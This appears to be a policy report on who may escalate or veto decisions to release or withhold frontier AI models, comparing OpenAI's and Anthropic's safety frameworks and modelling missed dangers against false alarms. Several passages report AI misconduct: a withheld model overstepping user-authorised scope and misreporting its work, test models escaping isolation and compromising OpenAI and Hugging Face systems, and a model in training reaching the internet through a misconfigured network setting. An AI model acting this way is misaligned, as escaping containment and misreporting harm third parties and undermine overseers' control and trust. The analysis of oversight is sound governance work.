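# Who may escalate concerns about releasing or withholding an AI model: safety staff, outside bodies and designated gatekeepers

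## How an AI company decides to release a model, and who can object

A company that has trained an advanced AI model has to decide whether and how to release it. It can offer the model to everyone, release it gradually, limit it to approved users, or keep it on its own servers and let customers use it remotely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of unsettled questions in the field, mentions several of these options and notes that different levels of risk may call for different ones. The company can also keep the model to itself, which is still a release decision.

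Withholding a model means either not releasing it at all or releasing it only to selected users or without some of its abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within the scope users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. Jain added that it was more persistent on difficult tasks than earlier models, so withholding it also denied users an improvement. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

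Before an AI company decides whether to release a model, a gatekeeper usually reviews it. A gatekeeper is a person or body whose job is to approve a release, advise on it or stop it. There is much less agreement about what should happen when someone else disagrees, such as an employee who tested the model or an outside organisation that examined it. They may object to releasing the model because they believe it will help people build weapons, or to withholding it because they think software maintainers need it this month.

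### From the end of training to the system card

Many large developers have set out how they will decide whether to release a model in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework. All twelve frameworks provide for some kind of accountability, inside or outside the company, but only nine set conditions under which the company would stop a planned release.

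OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it specifies who handles each step. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the details may have changed.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly worsens an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. The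 testers put their results in a Capabilities Report. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI's advisers can ask for slower work, such as attacks on the model by human experts or a laboratory study.

A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways this release could lead to severe harm, matches a safeguard to each, gives evidence that the safeguard works and estimates the remaining risk. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes Risk Reports that include its reasons for going ahead, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Such documents are partly measurements and partly arguments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a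 given use, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. That seems a good reason to have it reviewed by someone who did not help write it.

At OpenAI, the first such readers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It also commits to keeping its demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can, which is a small protection against withholding a model needlessly.

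The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model. That person may accept the remaining risk and may decide without the advisers, who cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A committee of the board can review the decision afterwards and demand information, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not require this review for every model.

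The last step is the system card, the developer's published safety report on a model. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for the release, leaving out what it thinks it must to protect safety or intellectual property. Other developers publish less. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that didn't mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised this omission. The newsletter acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders had no way to know. Objecting after the release would have achieved little, because DeepSeek had let anyone download the model and nobody can recall the copies.

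The staff who train and test a new model learn of it first. Colleagues elsewhere in the company may learn of it when it goes into internal use. At OpenAI, any employee can request a summary of the test results and of the advisers' recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material.

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. They learn of a model when the company invites them. The 2025 framework provides for such invitations only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants outside evaluation and suitable testers are available. Invitations have since started to come earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, gets access to some unreleased models, and METR will study alignment and monitoring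 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

Government bodies may also learn about a model when the company invites them to evaluate it. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the cyber abilities of a model called Astra before deploying it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

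The public normally learns of a release decision last, when the model launches and the company publishes its system card. But in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed while tests were still running that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that quietly shelves a model may never publish a system card for it, and people who would have wanted the model released cannot object to a decision they have not heard of.

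### The ladder of rights

Standing is a recognised right to raise a concern that the recipient must consider, which makes it stronger than merely being free to complain. Escalation means taking the concern to someone with more authority than the person who first dealt with it, inside or outside the company. A veto is the power to stop a release without anyone else's agreement. The table lists these rights from weakest to strongest.

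| Right of the objector | What follows when the objector uses it |
|---|---|
| To speak | Colleagues or managers hear the concern, but nobody has to act on it |
| To receive a reasoned answer | The decision-maker must consider the concern and explain why it does or does not change the decision |
| To reach the board | Directors hear the concern from the objector, without executives in between |
| To reach a regulator or the public | People outside the company learn of the concern and can use their own powers or pressure |
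| To delay a release | The company must wait, for a fixed time or until a review ends |
| To veto a release | The company cannot go ahead while the objector refuses |

The order is approximate. Someone may be free to write to a regulator but not be entitled to an answer from their own manager. Going public can also have a greater effect than a short delay, and nobody can undo it.

Measured against this ladder, the 2025 framework gives most people at OpenAI fairly weak rights. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework or a problem with how the company carries it out, and OpenAI commits to tracking such reports and investigating them appropriately. This is more than a right to speak but less than a right to a reasoned answer, since OpenAI does not promise to explain the outcome to the person who complained. An employee who thinks the company followed every rule but is about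 to release something dangerous has no violation to report, and neither does one who thinks the company is being too cautious. Even the advisory group has no strict right of delay, because the chief executive can go ahead without it.

The power to delay or veto a release helps only people who think the model should be held back. Someone who thinks the company has already waited too long can do no more than raise the concern with the board, the regulator or the public, unless one of them can order the company to reconsider.

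### A designated gatekeeper, or direct rights for others

A designated gatekeeper makes responsibility clear, because if a release goes badly, everyone knows who reviewed it and who signed off. A gatekeeper can also see everything, including test results that others can't. The most worrying results may themselves be instructions for doing harm, so a company has good reason not to circulate them. An objector who has read only a summary may therefore be alarmed by a problem that the full report resolves. A small body with a clear mandate can also act within hours when a new danger appears, and OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for this purpose.

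The weakness of this arrangement is that gatekeepers depend on the executives they are supposed to check. Executives can overrule a gatekeeper who only advises. They can also capture one, meaning that the gatekeeper comes to share their interests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whom to reappoint. Leadership does not control seats on the board's safety committee in the same way, but it briefs the committee's directors on the safety evaluations for major releases, so much of what they know comes from the people whose decisions they review.

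This explains why some staff are uneasy, though it doesn't show that anyone has judged badly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that employees with direct knowledge feared executives would choose profits over safety. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, but they are anonymous, so it is hard to say how widely their colleagues agree.

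Giving safety staff and outside bodies the right to escalate concerns directly is meant to provide scrutiny that does not depend on the gatekeeper. A tester who saw a model evade its controls can describe what happened without waiting for someone to pass a summary up the hierarchy. An outside evaluator has no launch date to meet. A gatekeeper who knows that others can ask the board to review a decision has a reason to write down better arguments for it the first time.

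Letting more people object also has drawbacks. More people know the details of unreleased models and their flaws, any of whom may leak them. Mistaken objections take up as much time as sound ones until someone has examined them. Responsibility can also become unclear, because an executive can point out that nobody used their right to object, while each person who could have objected assumed that someone else would.

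The two designs are compatible up to a point. A company can keep a single decision-maker and still let other people require that person, or the board, to reconsider, because a right to escalate does not change who decides. Most of the worry about blurred responsibility and endless delay applies to vetoes, which do change who decides, and to the rights that come close to a veto.

### Harm before there is a release

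For the most capable models, it is increasingly doubtful that release is still the moment that matters, because staff may by then already be relying on the model for programming and AI research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate protections for each. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. At this stage, OpenAI's employees can give the model access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to a summary in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

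A model can cause harm even before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its models internally, with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full strength. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. IT之家 reported that on 20 September another model, still in training, used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. A gatekeeper who reviewed only public releases would have had nothing to review in either case.

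Outsiders are least able to object while a model is used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that when a released model misbehaves, users notice and companies often respond, but internal use produces no such signals. Drug companies in the United States, by contrast, must give the regulator detailed trial protocols before and during testing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap with specific disclosures about internal use, some in system cards and some in confidential reports to regulators.

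Withholding a model does not settle whether it is safe. According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Even if an objector stops a release, the company may still use the model internally, with wider access to company systems than any customer would get.

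Companies have begun to add checks before wide internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework already called for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for cyberattack capability. For Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Staff who know about that evaluation can contest the decision to deploy the model internally, before the decision to release it, but outside evaluators can do so only if the company has already given them access.

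## One gatekeeper or many objectors: missed dangers against false alarms

A company deciding whether to release a model can miss a danger, by releasing one it should have stopped, or act on a false alarm, by stopping one it should have released. Letting more people object changes how often each mistake happens, and the effect depends largely on whether an objection stops the release or only leads to another review.

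### Two reviewers and a split verdict

Economists worked out the basic trade-off for investment projects in the 1980s. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In the discussion-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare two structures with two reviewers each. In a "hierarchy", both must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

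Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If both must approve, the organisation accepts 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. If one approval is enough, it accepts 96% of the good ones and 36% of the bad ones.

The two structures give the same result when the reviewers agree. When they split, the hierarchy rejects the project and the polyarchy accepts it. Sah and Stiglitz therefore reduce the choice to whether projects with split verdicts are, on average, worth accepting. If good and bad projects are equally common, and the gains and losses are equal, one approval should be enough when reviewers reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones. With AI models, the stakes are rarely equal. A missed danger may lead to deaths, while the harm from a false alarm varies. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a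 model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting any one unit veto a project is equivalent to requiring every unit's approval. A company that gives five employees a veto over a model's release is in effect requiring five more approvals.

A right to escalate instead sends a split verdict to another judge. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a preprint on combining human and machine decisions, cites earlier work in which such intermediate structures reached combinations of errors that neither pure form could. These structures required consulting more people.

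### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can act alone, and each wants to act only if it would benefit everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the highest estimate, however mistaken that is.

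Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one person in a group of N makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or about 50% for four people and 58% for five.

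When several people can each release a model, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for all of them. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked to the public. Meta had been giving access through an application process, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). The caution of everyone else who had the files made no difference, and, as with DeepSeek's release, nobody could recall the copies.

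When several people can each veto a release, the unilateralist's curse leads to too few releases instead of too many. The person who most overestimates the danger decides, and a useful model stays unreleased even though everyone else thinks it is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each person can also set a higher bar for acting, because their own judgement would be decisive only if everyone else disagreed. Or the group can take a majority vote or let one member decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though not that person's own errors. A designated gatekeeper is a more sensible version of the same remedy, and giving others a right to escalate concerns does not undermine it.

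Bostrom and colleagues themselves had doubts about discouraging lone action. They acknowledge that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he leaked, presumably thought he should not publish them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, draws on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful dissidents may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that a little more of it helped. Neither side settles whether people at AI companies are too quick or too slow to act alone.

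### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A gatekeeper stops 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Five safety staff each see less than the gatekeeper, and each would object to 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Among dangerous models and among safe ones, all six judge independently, so if one misses a danger, the others are no more likely to miss it. When staff can escalate, a board rules once on each contested model. It upholds 80% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones.

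| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper alone | 1 − 0.70 = 30% | 5% |
| Any of the five may veto | 0.30 × 0.60⁵ = 2.3% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95⁵ = 26.5% |
| Objections go to the board | 0.30 × [1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.60⁵)] = 7.9% | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 9.3% |

If the five staff have vetoes, a dangerous model is released only if the gatekeeper misses it and all five stay silent. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.60⁵, or 7.8%. But a safe model must now get past six people, each of whom wrongly stops one safe model in twenty.

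With escalation, at least one of the five objects to 92.2% of the dangerous models that the gatekeeper has cleared. The board upholds 80% of those objections, which stops 73.8% of these models. The other 26.2% are released. Because the gatekeeper clears 30% of dangerous models, that amounts to 7.9% of all dangerous models. At least one of the five also objects to 22.6% of safe models. The board wrongly upholds a fifth of those objections, which adds 4.3 percentage points to the 5% of safe models that the gatekeeper already blocks.

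In the formulas, a veto works like an appeal to a board that agrees with every objection, sound or not. Setting both of the board's rates, 0.80 and 0.20, to 1 turns the third row of the table into the second. A right to escalate is worth having only if the board can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

Which arrangement is best depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release one than to stop a safe one. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Adding escalation to the gatekeeper is then worthwhile if a missed danger is at least 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Going further and giving staff a veto is worthwhile only if a missed danger is at least about 28 times as bad. Someone who fears thousands of deaths will think it is much worse than that, so vetoes may still be justified for the worst dangers, though they are hard to justify for ordinary ones.

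So far nobody could appeal a decision to stop a model. Suppose the same five now can, and that each would contest 40% of wrong decisions to stop a model and 5% of right ones. If the board rules as before, it releases 73.8% of the safe models that the gatekeeper stopped and, by mistake, 4.5% of the dangerous ones. With both kinds of appeal, the company releases 11.0% of dangerous models and stops 5.6% of safe ones. Compared with the gatekeeper alone, it misses far fewer dangers and raises only slightly more false alarms.

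### When objectors think alike or are afraid

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five people judge independently. If the five always judge alike, perhaps because they trained together and read the same test report, they are no better than one person. An objection then reaches the board for only 40% of the dangerous models that the gatekeeper clears, and the company releases 0.30 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.40) = 20.4% of all dangerous models.

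Fear is about as harmful. If staff expect to lose their jobs for objecting, and each objects to only 10% of dangerous models instead of 40%, the company releases 0.30 × [1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.90⁵)] = 20.2% of dangerous models. With ten frightened staff instead of five, it still releases 14.4%, nearly twice the figure for five who feel safe.

Adding more objectors helps less and less, even when they are independent and unafraid. Increasing their number from five to ten would reduce missed dangers from 7.9% to 6.1%, but would raise false alarms from 9.3% to 12.6%. No number of objectors can bring missed dangers below 6%, because the board dismisses a fifth of sound objections. If there were still five objectors but the board upheld 90% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, missed dangers would fall to 5.1% and false alarms to 7.1%. A company that already has a few objectors would therefore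 do better to make them independent, protect them from retaliation and find a good reviewer than to recruit more of them.

Breast cancer screening is one of the few settings where researchers can measure both missed dangers and false alarms, because two people often read the same images and doctors later learn who was right. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which either reader could send a woman for further tests, even if the other disagreed. This resembles letting either of two reviewers veto a model's release. Adding the second reader raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7.

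The same data suggest that the readers were far from independent. The women had 866 cancers, including those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The first readers caught 616 of them, or 71%. If the second readers had been equally skilled and fully independent, they would have caught about 178 of the other 250, but they caught 82. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible to anyone, but a hidden danger in an AI model could likewise escape all its testers.

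England sends disagreements between readers to a third reader or a group, which is closer to escalation. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier analysis in which this arrangement found more cancers and recalled fewer women than a single reader would have. It could do both because arbitration can also cancel a recall, much as an appeal against withholding can lead to the release of a safe model.

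Cooper and colleagues studied 1.1 million English screenings to see whether readers influence each other. When the first reader recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing a decision not to recall made almost no difference. The study was observational, so differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a reason to ask safety staff for their assessments before they hear the gatekeeper's.

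AI reviewers would be an inexpensive way to add objectors, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject answers, claims and computer programs. Asking one model repeatedly gave nearly the same errors each time. Openly available models from different families still had an average error correlation of about 0.6 (0 means independent errors and 1 means identical errors). Li and Hai calculate that if each judge is right 80% of the time and correlations are in the measured range, a majority vote would still have 21% to 90% of a single judge's error rate, even with infinitely many judges. None of the tasks involved release decisions, where the correlations might be higher or lower.

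### What the example leaves out

The example does not account for delay, although 21.5% of safe models go to the board after the gatekeeper has cleared them. The board releases four-fifths of these, so about one safe model in six is delayed needlessly. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, list the time spent on decisions among the drawbacks of committees. A deadline for the board would limit the delay, but a hurried board may make worse decisions.

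Involving more people also raises the risk of leaks. Bostrom and colleagues note that the more journalists know a secret, the more likely one of them is to publish it. But staff can usually form a view from test results without a copy of the weights, so a company can let more people object without giving more people the means to release the model.

The example also assumes that everyone objects in good faith. At the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution, Bostrom and colleagues suspect that some vetoes reflect national interest and others honest disagreement. An employee might object to win resources for their team, and an outside body might object to slow down a company it dislikes. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show that an organisation requiring unanimous approval behaves roughly as if it had the preferences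 of whichever member likes each option least. If one of the five staff objected to every model, no model would be released if each of them had a veto. With escalation, the false alarm rate would rise from 9.3% to 24%, and probably by less once the board learned to discount that person's objections.

Finally, people may become less careful when they know that others are checking. Sah and Stiglitz show that when a project must pass two reviewers in a hierarchy, each rationally sets a looser standard than a reviewer whose approval is final. Coolen and colleagues likewise warn that their radiologists might have read differently without a second reader to catch their mistakes. At an AI company, the gatekeeper may rely on staff to speak up, while each employee relies on the gatekeeper and the other four employees. If that reduced the gatekeeper's detection of dangerous models from 70% to 50%, and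 each employee's rate of objection to them from 40% to 20%, the company would release 23.1% of dangerous models and lose most of the benefit of escalation.

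## The designated gatekeepers at AI companies

The gatekeeper in the worked example could stop a model's release. At OpenAI, the body that examines releases can only advise, and the chief executive decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a named officer together. Companies define these roles in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold companies to account.

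OpenAI published one such framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It refers readers to Appendix B of the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, so that appendix still applied a year after OpenAI wrote it.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

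OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, along with a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Under the 2025 framework, the group makes some decisions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for outside experts' opinions. These powers affect the evidence seen by the chief executive, who is not bound by them.

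The chief executive is also responsible for funding the work that the framework requires, and safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The same person therefore decides whether a safeguard is necessary and has to find the money for it. That is normal in a company, but it is a reason for someone else to see the advice.

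The advisers also depend on other staff for their evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, the framework does not guarantee the advisers a testing team of any particular size, or one that reports to them.

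The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above the chief executive. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief scientist and the head of security (Carrier Management, 2024), so some members were reviewing practices they helped to run. After its first 90-day review, it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns.

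By 2026 the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees the same kinds of risk for the purposes of European law. The Frontier Governance Framework does not explain what happens if the two boards disagree about a model.

The table sets out what OpenAI's published rules provide for each body.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
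|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Not stated in the framework |
| Who can dismiss them? | Not stated, but leadership can choose not to reappoint them | Not stated in the framework |
| What must they see? | Reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and other relevant material | Leadership's briefings on major releases, and any reports the committee demands |
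| Do they advise or decide? | They advise on the release | They can delay a release, together with the full board |
| Who can overrule them? | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Not stated in the framework |
| Does dissent go on record and upward? | The group records its decision and reasons, but no rule mentions dissent | No rule mentions dissent |
| Do they cover internal deployment? | Yes, for some significant systems | They can review leadership's decisions on those systems |

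### When a reviewer disagrees

The biggest gap in OpenAI's framework concerns disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and the framework does not provide for a vote, set a minimum attendance or state how many members the group has. The chair could therefore recommend releasing a model that most members thought too dangerous, without having to mention their objections.

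A conscientious chair would probably mention dissenting views. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and a fair account would include the losing arguments. But leadership expects the role of chair to rotate, so the practice could change from one year to the next. The Safeguards Report must also list notable limitations of its information. These might reveal doubts about a test, but staff prepare the report before the group considers it, so it can't record how the group divided.

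Split verdicts, the cases that mattered in Sah and Stiglitz's model, are an easy way to spot releases that need another look. If directors knew which releases had divided the advisers, they could concentrate on those. Otherwise they have to examine every release closely or choose by some other sign, such as how much publicity a model is likely to get.

OpenAI's leadership also has no explicit duty to tell the board's committee when it rejects the group's advice. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. A rule requiring that the committee receive every dissent and rejected recommendation would add a page or two of paperwork and need not delay any release.

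Someone who thinks OpenAI is being too cautious has even fewer ways to escalate that concern. The Safety Advisory Group reviews deployments, and the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI plans to release. If the chief executive shelves a model, no rule requires the group to consider whether that was a mistake. In principle the board could order the company to release it, but no step in the process would prompt the board to do so.

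### Internal use and unfinished rules

OpenAI's gatekeepers have some authority before a public release. The 2025 framework covers significant AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. OpenAI can also apply the framework to a model in training if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

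The Frontier Governance Framework also applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. For the models it covers, OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. This document draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Someone who objects later could argue that one of the listed conditions has come true, which is easier than arguing that the original decision was careless.

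In November 2026 OpenAI described two further safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews, and the board's committee may oversee them. By contrast, the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covered. OpenAI may not have intended to reduce the group's role, but an employee who wanted the group to examine a model before internal use could not rely on the new wording to guarantee it.

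OpenAI's rules for the most dangerous models were incomplete when it first needed them. Its 2025 framework did not list the safeguards necessary for a model at the Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting it, and many research projects involving Astra were on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, as Free Press Journal reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

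OpenAI was therefore still tightening its standards when it already had a model to judge by them. This may have been unavoidable, because nobody can write detailed safeguards for abilities they have not yet seen. But it gives the people who write the standards a strong influence over the release decision. Executives have the final say on the standards too, because they can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework.

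OpenAI's other framework requires slightly more scrutiny of changes. The company must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland, and must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. The framework gives both bodies oversight of the changes but does not mention approval by either.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The announcement matters most to outsiders, because it lets them know that the requirements have been lowered and gives them a specific claim to dispute.

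OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, and said OpenAI was working on a framework for this. Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a new edition of the rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

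### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversee how it carried out the policy. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If both had to agree, each had a veto, which OpenAI's advisers have never had.

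Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with the report behind it and the feedback they had received from inside and outside the company. An employee's written objection could therefore reach the directors along with the decision. Neither the board nor the Trust had to approve the release, though changes to the policy itself required the board's approval, after it consulted the Trust.

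The Trust is an independent body that began with five trustees, whose backgrounds included AI safety and national security. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Their main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

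This makes the Trust more independent of executives than OpenAI's advisory group, but its influence on any one release is indirect. It can elect directors who take safety seriously, and they can replace a chief executive who doesn't. That may affect how the company behaves over several years, but it is of little use to a tester who finds a problem a week before launch.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 division of powers may no longer hold. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the new version introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models together. A combined report may reveal dangers that no single model's test results would, such as a weakness that several models share. But a reviewer may need a separate document to judge a launch that doesn't coincide with a report. A May 2026 revision changed how Anthropic updates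 its assessment of individual models between regular reports.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic now needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly, which is an improvement on relying on executives to decide when the trustees need to know something. None of these changes lets the Trust veto a release. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the Trust, which gives the trustees a public platform.

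The rewrite also weakened the rules that a gatekeeper could invoke. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom is much less useful to an objector than a duty to pause, which would let an officer tell the chief executive that the company is breaking its own policy. Without such a duty, the officer can only argue that pausing would be wise.

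Calvin also criticised a separate document, Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. This is a critic's reading, and the Responsible Scaling Policy may provide protections that the framework lacks. Staff worried about a model in internal use would still need to know which document applied before they could claim that anyone had broken a rule.

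Judgement has become more important at Anthropic because measurements have become less decisive. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore did not rely on those assessments alone and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The choice of gatekeeper matters more when test results are unclear, because experts could reasonably disagree and the gatekeeper's judgement may decide the outcome.

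Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes quickly, and the change log makes the revisions easy to follow. But an employee who learned the rules in January could be wrong about them by summer.

### Other developers and an early joint board

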